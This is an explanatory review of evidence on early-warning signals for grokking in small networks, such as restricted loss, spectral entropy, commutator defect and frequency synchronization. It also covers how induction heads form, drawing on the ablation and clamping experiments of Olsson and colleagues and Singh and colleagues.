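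The selection makes sense for studying plateaus, since a short plateau leaves little room for pulses. But it makes the four runs used to compare the measures a small sample of unusually clean cases. Restricted loss may or may not give more warning in runs where test accuracy rises gradually. The negative result is good evidence that these measures can fail, but weak evidence of how often they do.

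Selection is less of a concern for the ordered responses on modular addition, where Lin used the first 16 seeds without screening and found very similar patterns in all of them. Selection was stricter on sparse parity than on parity matching, with 24 of 500 runs accepted.

None of this tests for false alarms. The 823 parity-matching runs that missed 95 per cent accuracy would have been a natural comparison group, but the pulse score is hard to apply to them. Calculating it requires the time at which each branch reaches 90 per cent, so a starting point gets no score for increases if any of its five increase branches never reaches that level. The same applies to decreases.

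### Was no circuit forming, or did the projection miss it?

The late rise in the checkerboard shows that the complete rule had little effect on the network's output until shortly before generalization, but parts of a circuit could have existed earlier. For example, a network could solve the task by working out the parity of each number separately and then combining the two results. It could learn the first step without producing any checkerboard.

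Suppose the checkerboard's strength is 4 times the product of three quantities, each between 0 and 1: how well the network represents the parity of the first number, how well it represents the parity of the second, and how well it combines the two parities.

| First parity | Second parity | Combination | Strength s | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.662 |
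| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.018 |

In the fourth row, the network represents both parities perfectly, yet restricted loss is no better than at the start. The measurement of the fourth hidden layer could miss this progress too, because Lin reported only the layer's checkerboard component. The Fourier analysis also defines a separate component for each number's parity, but Lin didn't report how those components changed in the fourth layer or earlier ones.

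This can't be the whole explanation. Restricted loss in modular addition also tracks waves that the network has already combined, yet it began to fall well before test loss did. Perhaps the parts develop together in modular addition and one after another in parity matching, or perhaps parity matching has little to detect until late in training. Both remain possible without an analysis of the trained networks.

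Results on related tasks are a reason to look closer to the input. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated in advance which patterns a network's input embeddings need to complete the table of a group, such as the shuffles of five objects. During ordinary training, the embeddings moved towards those patterns long before test accuracy rose. When they restricted the embeddings to the patterns from the start, the median time to generalize on the five-object shuffles fell from 64,050 steps to 150. This is good evidence that most of the delay on that task comes from forming the input patterns.

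The last hidden layer can also show progress before the network's output does. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At successive checkpoints they fitted a linear probe to that layer, using only the training pairs. In all 20 runs, the probe reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. But in their transformers, the probe reached 50 per cent after the network did, so this method doesn't reliably give a warning either.

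A linear probe could also fail in parity matching if the last hidden layer contains the two parities separately, because no weighted sum of two signs is positive exactly when the signs agree. A more direct check would measure how strongly the first-layer weights alternate between even and odd numbers. By chance, this pattern would account for about 1/48 of the weights' squared size, or 2 per cent. If the share rose well above that during the plateau, the projection had missed part of the circuit. If it stayed near 2 per cent until generalization, that would be much stronger evidence that little was forming.

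## Early-warning signals that need no knowledge of the circuit

Researchers must know which part of a network's output to keep in order to compute restricted loss. Several preprints from 2026 propose signals that seem to avoid this requirement because they track general properties of the network, such as how tightly its activations cluster. The evidence comes from small networks on algorithmic tasks, mostly with 20 runs or fewer per task.

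### Order, timing and discrimination

These papers make three kinds of claim about early-warning signals, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the signal appears before the network generalizes. The second is that it predicts when the network will generalize. The third is that it appears in runs that will generalize and not in runs that won't.

The easiest thing to show is that a signal comes before generalization. In *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, a signal based on wave frequencies did so in all nine training configurations. If the signal were equally likely to come before or after generalization, the chance of all nine results going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004 (a two-sided sign test). This is strong evidence by the usual standards.

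But almost anything that happens early in training passes this test. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), a larger study by the same author, has since replaced the paper. Of its 180 training runs, 179 generalized, and all 179 memorized their training examples first. Memorization therefore passes the sign test with a p-value below 10⁻⁵³, but nobody would take it as evidence that a generalizing circuit is forming.

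Small samples also leave the order uncertain. If a signal comes first in all ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often it comes first is 69 to 100 per cent. The lower bound is 69 per cent because a signal that comes first at that rate would still do so in all ten runs about 2.5 per cent of the time. These calculations can't give a false-alarm rate, because they include only runs that generalized.

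### Computing the signals

The measure in *ILDR* is the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It compares the distance between groups of activations with the spread inside each group. To compute it, researchers:

1. Run the checkpoint on up to 1,500 held-out problems and record the activations just before the final layer.
2. Group the activations by correct answer and find the average of each group, called its centroid.
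3. Divide the mean squared distance between pairs of centroids by the mean squared distance of activations from their own centroid.

Suppose each activation is a single number and there are two possible answers. Problems with one answer produce 0 and 4, and problems with the other produce 2 and 6. The centroids are 2 and 4, so the squared distance between them is 4. The mean squared distance from the activations to their own centroid is also 4, so the ratio is 1. If training moves the activations to 1 and 3 for one answer and 3 and 5 for the other, the centroids don't change, but the mean squared distance to them falls to 1 and the ratio rises to 4.

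The signal is the first step at which the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The main test used a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the multiplication table modulo 97, with eight seeds.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions the activations vary in. They record the activations before the final layer for 512 fixed training examples and compute how much of the total variance lies along each of d independent directions. (These amounts are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.) If p_k is the share of direction k, the spectral entropy is

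H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln d.

With four directions, equal shares give an entropy of 1. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 0.68, and shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 0.12. Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, using ten seeds, and measured the entropy every 200 steps. They count a fall of more than 0.05 over a window of five measurements as the signal.

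Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The method starts with two random batches, A and B. From the current weights, take one small training step on A and then one on B. Then return to the starting point and take the steps in the opposite order. The signal depends on how far apart the two end points are:

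D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the start, and η is the step size. If the gradients did not change along the way, the order of the steps would not matter and D would be zero. Xu calls D the commutator defect and takes the median over five pairs of batches. The signal is the first measurement at which this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

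Xu developed this rule on modular arithmetic and then applied it to two new tasks. In SCAN, a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, a network trained on only 50 strings of parentheses gives the nesting depth at each position in a string. Each task had 13 to 16 runs, with learning rates that spanned a factor of at least 100.

Sivasankar's frequency synchronization degree, or FSD, measures how many neurons share the same strongest frequency. For each neuron, average the activation over all problems with the same answer, decompose the resulting list of averages into waves, and note the strongest wave. If s is the share of neurons that have the most popular frequency and R is the number of possible frequencies, then

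FSD = (s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R).

The degree is 1 if all neurons share one frequency and 0 if they are spread evenly across the frequencies. In the larger study, the signal is a degree of at least 0.50 that lasts for 500 steps. For multiplication modulo 97, where R is 48, about 51 per cent of the neurons must share a frequency to reach that threshold. Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers with 20 seeds on each of nine tasks. Three of the tasks were multiplication, and the other six involved combining elements in groups.

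Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, proposes two measures that take less compute and need only the network's attention activations: the average similarity between attention heads and the spread in attention entropy. Verma presents them as a way to follow memorization, generalization and collapse during training, which is a weaker claim than saying they predict generalization.

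### How often the signal came first

| Signal | Task | Came first | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | multiplication modulo 97 | 8 of 8 runs | 500 to 1,300, mean 950 |
| Spectral entropy | addition modulo 97 | 10 of 10 | mean 1,020 |
| Spectral entropy | shuffles of five objects | 5 of 10 | not given |
| Commutator defect | SCAN | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Commutator defect | Dyck | 15 of 15 | 200 to 65,000 |
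| FSD | multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113 | 49 of 60 | means of 1,960, 1,237 and 405 |

These counts leave out runs that never generalized. They are reasonable evidence that the signals usually come before generalization. The main exception is spectral entropy on shuffles, which Truong and colleagues attribute to these networks generalizing quickly relative to the 1,000-step detection window.

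The lead times are less reliable, because they depend on what counts as generalizing. In the main analysis of Dyck, Xu required a test accuracy of 98 per cent in three consecutive evaluations. At a learning rate of 0.001, the three seeds had leads of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps. In another analysis of the same seeds, Xu required 95 per cent only once, and the leads fell to 400, 1,200 and 800 steps.

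The distance ratio has a related problem, because computing it requires held-out problems with their correct answers, and anyone who has those can also compute test accuracy. For five of its runs, *ILDR* reports the accuracy 200 steps after the signal, which was 35, 32, 37, 7 and 99 per cent. Guessing would give about 1 per cent. So for at least part of the reported lead, test accuracy was already climbing towards the 95 per cent mark. It would be fairer to compare the ratio with test loss, or with a much lower accuracy threshold.

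The ratio also gave no warning when the training set was larger. With 40 per cent of the table, the network generalized at step 3,000 and the signal came 500 steps later. With 50 per cent, both came at step 3,100. *ILDR* attributes this to the activations reorganizing at about the same time as the network generalizes when data is plentiful. A simpler possibility is that the baseline at step 3,000 already included most of the change, so the ratio had little room to rise. Each of these results comes from a single seed.

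### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

A signal can work as a warning only if researchers set its threshold before they know the outcome. Most of the rules above meet this condition. The threshold for the distance ratio came from a preliminary sweep on one separate seed and stayed fixed afterwards. Xu kept the rule from the earlier work on modular arithmetic, and Sivasankar set the threshold of 0.50 before the larger set of runs.

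The first version of the FSD work had no such rule. It reported that the degree reached its "post-grokking level" 500 to 3,000 steps before generalization, but nobody knows that level until the network has generalized.

Two warning rules use spectral entropy. The first, a fall of 0.05, produced the mean lead of 1,020 steps and does not depend on how a run ends. The second, a critical threshold of 0.609, does depend on it, because the threshold is the average entropy of Truong and colleagues' ten networks at the step when they generalized. They claim that every network fell below this threshold before it generalized. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the entropy as falling steadily, because one network still had an entropy of 0.654 when it generalized. In a separate set of five runs, three of the networks were above 0.609 when they generalized.

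The moment of generalization is also an arbitrary point to measure. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that networks trained on modular arithmetic keep compressing their embeddings for tens of thousands of steps after they generalize. Truong measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions an embedding uses. At the transition, it was 3 to 5 times its final value in a feedforward network without attention and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. Because effective rank is still falling at the transition, a threshold measured there depends on how generalization is defined.

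### Predicting when a network will generalize

Xu claims that the commutator defect precedes generalization by a predictable lead time. For a network that generalizes at step t, the lead time is about C·t^α, with α = 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. The fits look good, with R² of 0.99 and 0.91 respectively. Xu concludes that slower runs give proportionally more warning.

The formula can't forecast generalization by itself, because it needs the time of generalization as an input. A signal with no connection to generalization would also fit it. Suppose a signal always appears at step 500, and three networks generalize at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The signal then leads generalization by 500, 9,500 and 99,500 steps. Fitting the same formula to these numbers gives an exponent of 1.15 and an R² of 0.996.

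Some of Xu's data look much like this example. In all three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the signal appeared at step 200, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The fitted formula for SCAN also fails for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, because it gives a lead longer than the run itself. One of the SCAN runs in the fit took 115,000 steps.

Truong and colleagues offer a formula that researchers could apply during training:

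steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

An entropy of 0.70 gives a forecast of about 4,700 steps until the network generalizes. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the network might generalize at once or take more than 10,000 steps.

The reported accuracy of these forecasts is misleading. Truong and colleagues fitted the formula to nine runs, predicted the tenth, and found an average error of 3.2 per cent. But they measured this error one step before each network generalized, when a forecast of "now" would have been almost perfect. They also report an average advance warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first forecast that came within 20 per cent of the right answer. Nobody could have recognized that forecast as accurate at the time, and a drifting forecast can pass through the right value by accident.

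Sivasankar's test of timing is more convincing. Within each task, Sivasankar ranked the runs by when the signal appeared and by when the network generalized. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean they were identical.

In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between signal and generalization varied more from seed to seed than the time of generalization did. On multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation was 1,110 steps for the gap and 549 for the generalization time. In those eight tasks, guessing the usual generalization time would have produced smaller errors than waiting for the signal and adding the usual gap. The distance ratio has not passed such a test either. In the five runs that used it to decide when to stop training, the gap ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps.

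Sivasankar's explanation is that agreement between neurons reflects the growth of the circuit but not how fast memorization decays. This also fits the finding that restricted loss does not predict the transition.

### What a Fourier signal assumes

The first version of the FSD work described the measure as "requiring no prior knowledge of the circuit". Like the Gini coefficient in modular addition, it doesn't require researchers to know the key frequencies, but they do need to know that the network uses waves. For FSD, they also need to know in which order to list the answers.

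Sivasankar later showed how much the order matters. For multiplication modulo a prime, the right order is by successive powers, the same order that made the kernel machines' sensitivity tables circulant. In 60 networks trained on multiplication, Sivasankar computed the degree from identical activations in different orders. The signal came before generalization in 49 networks with the order of powers, but in only 2 with the ordinary order 1, 2, 3 and so on.

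Part of this difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in the order of powers and so have less far to rise. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison, requiring the same rise from each order's untrained level. The order of powers still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime. The advantage disappeared on one other task, which combines the rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon. About half of the structure in those networks was in components that the measure leaves out.

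FSD requires less knowledge than restricted loss but still depends on understanding the task. A researcher who listed the answers in the ordinary order would have had almost no warning, although the structure was there. Spectral entropy and the commutator defect are better in this respect because researchers can compute both from training examples alone.

### Runs that never generalize

False alarms matter because many runs fail, as 823 of Lin's 1,000 initial parity-matching runs did. Suppose a signal appeared in all 177 successful runs and in 10 per cent of the failed ones. Then 82 of the 259 alarms, about a third, would be false. If it appeared in half of the failed runs, 70 per cent of the alarms would be false.

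In earlier work cited by Sivasankar, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the first few epochs whether a network would grok at all. They looked for oscillations in the learning curve and used a Fourier transform of the curve to measure the strength of the slow ones. This requires no knowledge of the task, since the transform applies to the learning curve and not to the network's activations.

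The newer papers contain much less evidence on this question. All the runs in the eight-seed test of the distance ratio generalized, as did all but one of Sivasankar's 180. Xu trained six control networks without weight decay, none of which generalized, and reports no false positives, but counts a false positive as a control that generalized rather than one in which the signal appeared. Xu also reports that curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in earlier modular-arithmetic controls that did not generalize. This is well above the tenfold condition, so only the requirement that the defect exceed 20 could have prevented false alarms there. Even if none of the six controls had shown the signal, the 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate would reach 46 per cent.

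The defect could also rise just because the gradients shrink. The distance between the two end points is roughly proportional to the curvature times the size of the gradients, and Xu divides it by the size of the gradients twice. If the gradients became ten times smaller while the curvature stayed the same, the defect would become ten times larger. Gradients usually shrink as a network memorizes its training examples, so memorization might cause the rise, although the curvature may shrink too. The controls should rule out this possibility.

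Truong and colleagues report a false alarm. They trained a feedforward network on arithmetic modulo 41, and it memorized the training examples within 500 steps. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They attribute the failure to the architecture and conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for generalization. But other feedforward networks have learned modular addition, so a researcher could not dismiss such an alarm based on the architecture alone.

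Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, found a cleaner way to produce runs that fail. They trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, which normally leads to grokking, but split the data so that a + b and b + a were always both in the training set or both in the test set. With the same network, settings and number of examples, test accuracy stayed low in all ten seeds. When they relaxed the rule so that only about 70 per cent of such pairs stayed together, grokking gradually returned.

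These failed runs also showed two proposed indicators. Training loss spiked suddenly, a pattern that earlier research had linked to grokking, and strength was concentrated in a few wave frequencies, though much less than in a network that generalized. This weaker concentration is evidence against treating any concentration as a warning, but it doesn't refute a measure with a suitable threshold. The loss spikes also differ from the slow oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues used. Still, the split would make a good test for all the signals in this literature, because the failed runs resemble the successful ones so closely.

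### Interventions

Several of these papers also change the training process to test whether the signal has a causal role, but none of them changes the signal alone.

*ILDR* changed the learning rate or weight decay at the step when the distance ratio crossed its threshold. Averaged over three seeds, a fivefold increase in the learning rate moved generalization from step 5,567 to step 4,900, and tripling weight decay moved it to step 5,000. When the learning rate was cut to a tenth, two of the three runs did not generalize within 20,000 steps. It is unclear how long these changes lasted. A table caption gives 500 steps, but cutting weight decay delayed generalization by more than 10,000 steps, which is hard to reconcile with such a brief change.

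These results don't show that the signal marks a special moment, because the same changes weren't tried at other moments for comparison, as in Lin's pulse experiments.

Xu's interventions acted more directly on how the weights moved. Some added noise or a single push meant to increase the defect, and others removed or penalized the part of the gradient outside the network's main directions of movement. The push cut the time to generalize on Dyck from about 2,900 steps to 1,500, but it prevented generalization on SCAN and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Noise helped on SCAN, where the noisy run took about 8,500 steps and the fastest ordinary run about 9,500, an improvement of 11 per cent rather than the 32 per cent Xu reports.

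Removing or penalizing part of the gradient delayed or prevented generalization on all three tasks. Xu takes this to show that the curvature is necessary. But these interventions also restrict what the network can learn, so they would probably delay generalization whether or not curvature matters.

Truong and colleagues tried to keep spectral entropy high by mixing each example's activations (90 per cent) with those of another example in the batch (10 per cent) at every training step. The average time to generalize rose from 14,360 steps to 19,420. The evidence for this delay is modest, with a one-sided p-value of 0.044, or about 0.09 two-sided. When they also kept the weight norm on its usual course, 28 of 30 networks generalized, after 22,664 steps on average.

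The second experiment is good evidence that mixing causes a delay that changes in weight norm don't explain. It is weaker evidence about entropy, because mixing also adds interference from other examples and alters the gradients, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also fit poorly with the claim that generalization requires a fall in entropy. They report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first experiment generalized.

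Sivasankar has withdrawn the causal claim for FSD. The original intervention changed weight decay after the neurons had synchronized and never changed the synchronization itself. Sivasankar also withdrew the original significance test, because shuffling the labels, which should have shown what the score looks like by chance, hardly changed the score. FSD may also measure the wrong part of the network. In one modular-addition run from the earlier work, removing the measured layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The synchronized neurons may therefore accompany the main computation without carrying it out.

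## Induction heads: attention scores and interventions during training

Researchers can intervene more directly on induction heads because the quantity of interest is an attention pattern, meaning how much a head attends to each earlier token. They can fix that pattern in its final form from the first step of training and test whether the capability develops sooner.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "red fox" and later "red", the head raises the logit of "fox". The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training.

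### The circuit on a short sequence

An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position. The head then copies information, called the value, from the positions it attends to.

On the sequence "red fox ran red", the circuit works in three steps:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from "fox" to "red" and records at the "fox" position that the token before it was "red".
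2. In layer 2, the induction head computes a query at the second "red" that matches positions whose preceding token was "red". The key at "fox" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "fox" to the output and raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because the "fox" position contains no information about "red" until layer 1 adds it. Each head is also of little use alone, because the induction head needs the layer 1 head's record of preceding tokens to find a match, and nothing else uses that record.

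### Prefix matching and the jump in in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed induction heads through the training of 34 transformers at Anthropic to test whether they account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights.

Their prefix-matching score uses 25 random tokens, repeated four times. At each token in the later copies, an induction head should attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of that token. The score is the average share of the head's attention that goes to those tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 3 per cent. Three induction heads the team picked out in their largest model scored between 75 and 94 per cent. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score highly by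 relying on which words usually follow which.

A head with a high prefix-matching score doesn't necessarily copy anything, so Olsson and colleagues also measured whether each head raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered that logit.

Both scores require much less hindsight than restricted loss. A researcher has to know what an induction head does, but can score every head at every checkpoint without a fully trained network or a labelled test set.

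The in-context learning score measures the capability itself. It is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, so a more negative score is better. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. After an abrupt change it was about 0.4 lower, which means the model gave the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The score then stayed nearly constant for the rest of training, and it was almost the same in models of very different sizes.

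The change happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, 1 or 2 per cent of the way through for the large models. Induction heads appeared in the same window. In one-layer models, which can't form the circuit, no induction heads appeared and in-context learning barely improved.

The change also produced a small bump in the training loss, so it was not hidden in the way that grokking is. Olsson and colleagues examined its effect on individual words in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursley", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Both effects are what one would expect from a rule that finds the last occurrence of a word and copies what followed it.

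These results don't show that the prefix-matching score rises before the capability changes. Olsson and colleagues report that the heads and the capability changed together, but they saved the larger models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so their data for those models could hardly have shown anything else. For most of these models, the checkpoints near the window fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one lies inside it.

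### Which evidence was causal

Olsson and colleagues point out that the models might have learned at this stage to combine heads across layers in general. That would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time, and the other circuits could account for part of the improvement.

They tested the connection by changing the architecture so that induction heads were easier to form. In an ordinary transformer, the key at "fox" comes from the "fox" position alone. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends it with the key of the position before:

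new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1).

The network learns the mixing weight s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If s is 0.5, half of the key at "fox" comes from "red", so the head can match on the preceding token without needing an earlier layer.

With this change, one-layer models improve abruptly, which they don't do without it, and two-layer models do so earlier in training. The timing of in-context learning therefore depends on how easily a network can use the preceding token when it looks for a match. But the experiment covers only models with one or two layers. The change also makes every circuit that relies on the preceding token easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of induction heads.

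Ablations provide stronger evidence about trained networks. In models with one to six layers, Olsson and colleagues removed each head in turn at many checkpoints while holding the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The team considers the evidence less conclusive for small models that also have layers of neurons, because those layers can combine the outputs of several heads in complicated ways.

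The team ran no such ablations on its full-scale models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion weights, so the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in those models is correlational. Some heads in the largest model meet the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also help to translate between languages or match abstract patterns. These examples make a wider role plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning such heads account for.

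Even in small models, the literal rule doesn't capture everything that induction heads do. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing a head's attention with an idealised pattern. For a previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For an induction head, a simple exact-matching rule recovered about 65 per cent, and also matching on the last two tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. A score based on exact repetition therefore captures most of what an induction head does but misses perhaps a quarter.

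### Induction strength on five tokens

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the circuit forms in a network small enough to train in seven minutes on a laptop. They trained it on images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two different characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label.

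With characters A and B and labels 0 and 1, a sequence might be "A 0 B 1 A", and the right answer is 0. The team drew the labels at random for every sequence, so memorizing which label went with which character didn't help. They used 50 characters and five labels, which gave 78,400 training sequences. A frozen image-recognition network turned the characters into vectors. The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no layers of neurons.

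Accuracy first rose to 50 per cent and stayed there. The network had learned that the answer must be one of the two labels in the sequence, and it gave both about the same probability. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The network also did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels held out of training.

Singh and colleagues define the induction strength of a head as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. On "A 0 B 1 A", this is the fifth token's attention to the second token minus its attention to the fourth. Taking the difference gives a score of zero to a head that attends heavily but equally to both labels, since it has not learned to choose between them.

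The strength of the heads rose when the loss fell, so it gives little warning. A simplified case suggests why. Suppose that one head puts all its attention on the two labels and that the network copies perfectly, giving each label a probability equal to its share of the attention:

| Attention to correct label | Attention to wrong label | Induction strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
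| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Any increase in strength immediately lowers the loss. The score measures the result of the whole matching process, just before the output, so any hidden progress would have to be in the parts that make the match possible.

The sign of the score can also mislead, since a researcher who waits for a positive score would miss a circuit that works with a negative one. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, giving it a strength of −1. The network still learned the task by copying both labels from the sequence and subtracting the wrong one. When there were only two labels, such "anti-induction" heads sometimes formed without intervention.

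### Several heads that can each do the job

All eight heads in layer 2 showed some induction, and Head 3 was the strongest and the first to form. Singh and colleagues removed one head at a time from the trained network. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by only a percentage point or two, and removing any other head had practically no effect.

With every other layer-2 head removed, Head 3 reached 98 per cent accuracy and Head 2 reached 75 per cent, where picking one of the two labels at random would give 50 per cent. A head's accuracy on its own correlated well with its induction strength, and this held across five random seeds. The standard ablation therefore made most of the heads look irrelevant, although several could do much of the task by themselves. The heads' contributions add up, so the others compensate for any one that is removed.

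The team also trained networks with only one layer-2 head active from the start. Each of the eight heads alone learned the task nearly perfectly, but later than the full network. The extra heads are therefore not necessary, but they speed up learning.

The three previous-token heads in layer 1 overlapped in a similar way. One could support three induction heads, and the strongest induction head could work with any of the three previous-token heads.

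Because of this redundancy, ablating one head may have no effect even though it performs induction, so a small effect is poor evidence that a measure based on that head is tracking the wrong thing. It is also hard to know in advance which head to follow. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and formed first in the full network, but the order of the other heads differed between the two settings. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was the third slowest when trained alone. Scoring all heads and using the highest or total score is safer because it removes the need to choose one, but it doesn't make the signal appear any earlier.

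### Clamping parts of the circuit

Ablating saved checkpoints can't show what drives learning, so Singh and colleagues clamped chosen activations, holding them at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learned.

The researchers clamped activations instead of weights because two networks can store the same information in different internal directions. A new network learned quickly when given a trained first layer from a network with the same starting weights. Trained first layers from networks with other seeds helped much less, although they performed the same function.

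For the main experiments, only Head 3 was active in layer 2. The team used four clamps, alone or together:

- **Previous-token attention.** One head in layer 1 always puts all its attention on the preceding token.
- **The whole contribution of layer 1.** For each sequence, the team ran the network twice. On the first run, they gave layer 2 the tokens "A A 0 B A", which is what perfect previous-token heads would supply for "A 0 B 1 A", and recorded where Head 3 attended. On the second run, layer 2 received the original sequence but used the recorded attention.
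- **The match.** Head 3 puts all its attention on the correct label. This makes layer 1's help with matching unnecessary.
- **The copy.** The scores that Head 3 assigns to the two labels before they become attention shares serve directly as the logits of those labels. The network no longer has to learn how to copy a label to the output.

| Clamped | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
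| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | almost everything | much the same |
| All of layer 1's contribution | match and copy | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| The match | copy | smooth fall, no plateau |
| The copy | layer 1 and match | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and the copy | match | close to a smooth fall |

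Singh and colleagues identify three subcircuits from these curves. One attends to the preceding token and carries its identity forward, another matches the query to the right key, and a third copies the label to the output. The experiments show that copying also contributes to the delay. Earlier work had concentrated on finding the right token and treated copying as easy.

The evidence is more direct for matching and copying than for layer 1. The team trained matching and copying in isolation and saw nearly smooth curves, but they did not train layer 1 with the other two clamped. They infer its role from the abrupt drop that returns when layer 1 and matching have to develop together.

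Clamping only the previous-token attention is informative because researchers often use that attention as a progress measure for induction heads. Setting it to its final value from the start hardly changed the course of training. In this network, then, the formation of that pattern was not what held back the drop in loss. (The clamp supplies only the attention, so the network still had to learn what to copy from the preceding token and how to use it.)

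Forcing all eight layer-1 heads to attend to the preceding token severely slowed learning, perhaps because a clamp meant to supply one subcircuit can take away heads that another needs. Ablations of the trained network showed that its three previous-token heads mainly helped layer 2 find the right label, while the other five mainly helped it copy.

### How three smooth curves produce a jump

Singh and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a model in which three quantities, a, b and c, have to reach the right product. In their version the quantities are vectors. With single numbers and a target of 1, the loss is

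½(1 − abc)²,

and gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc. When b and c are small, a receives almost no push, as in Barak and colleagues' idealized parity network.

If each quantity that isn't clamped starts at 0.1, and clamped quantities are fixed at 1, the times are as follows:

| Clamped | Time until the loss has fallen by 10% | Time until it has fallen by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 9.5 |
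| c | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| b and c | 0.05 | 1.2 |

With nothing clamped, the first tenth of the improvement takes more than three quarters of the time. Clamping two quantities removes the plateau, and *a* then approaches its target exponentially. So the jump doesn't require any part of the circuit to form abruptly by itself.

A progress measure for the same example can be calculated by setting b and c to their final values at each point in an ordinary run and recomputing the loss, without changing the training. Singh and colleagues found that this measure also has a plateau and a jump, so it doesn't show that a would learn smoothly if b and c were held at their final values during training. They found the same in the real network. When they gave the induction head perfect attention at each checkpoint of a normal run, the loss still fell abruptly, although earlier than the loss in a similar measure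 for the rest of the circuit.

This is a good argument against using progress measures to find the separate parts of a circuit, but a weaker one against using them as a warning. In the example with single numbers, the measure has fallen by about half when the ordinary loss has fallen by only a tenth. The obstacle to using it this way is again that a researcher needs to know the final values of b and c.

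### Predicting what will delay the circuit

The three subcircuits also helped explain why some training data lengthens the plateau. Using either more characters or more labels delayed the drop in loss. Singh and colleagues repeated the clamping experiments to see which subcircuit was responsible.

Adding characters made the match slower to learn but not the copy, while adding labels made the copy much harder to learn and left the time needed for the match about the same. With only layer 1 clamped and the whole induction head left to develop, both changes to the data slowed learning, so their separate causes could no longer be told apart. The results held for most random seeds, although networks with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as networks with 10.

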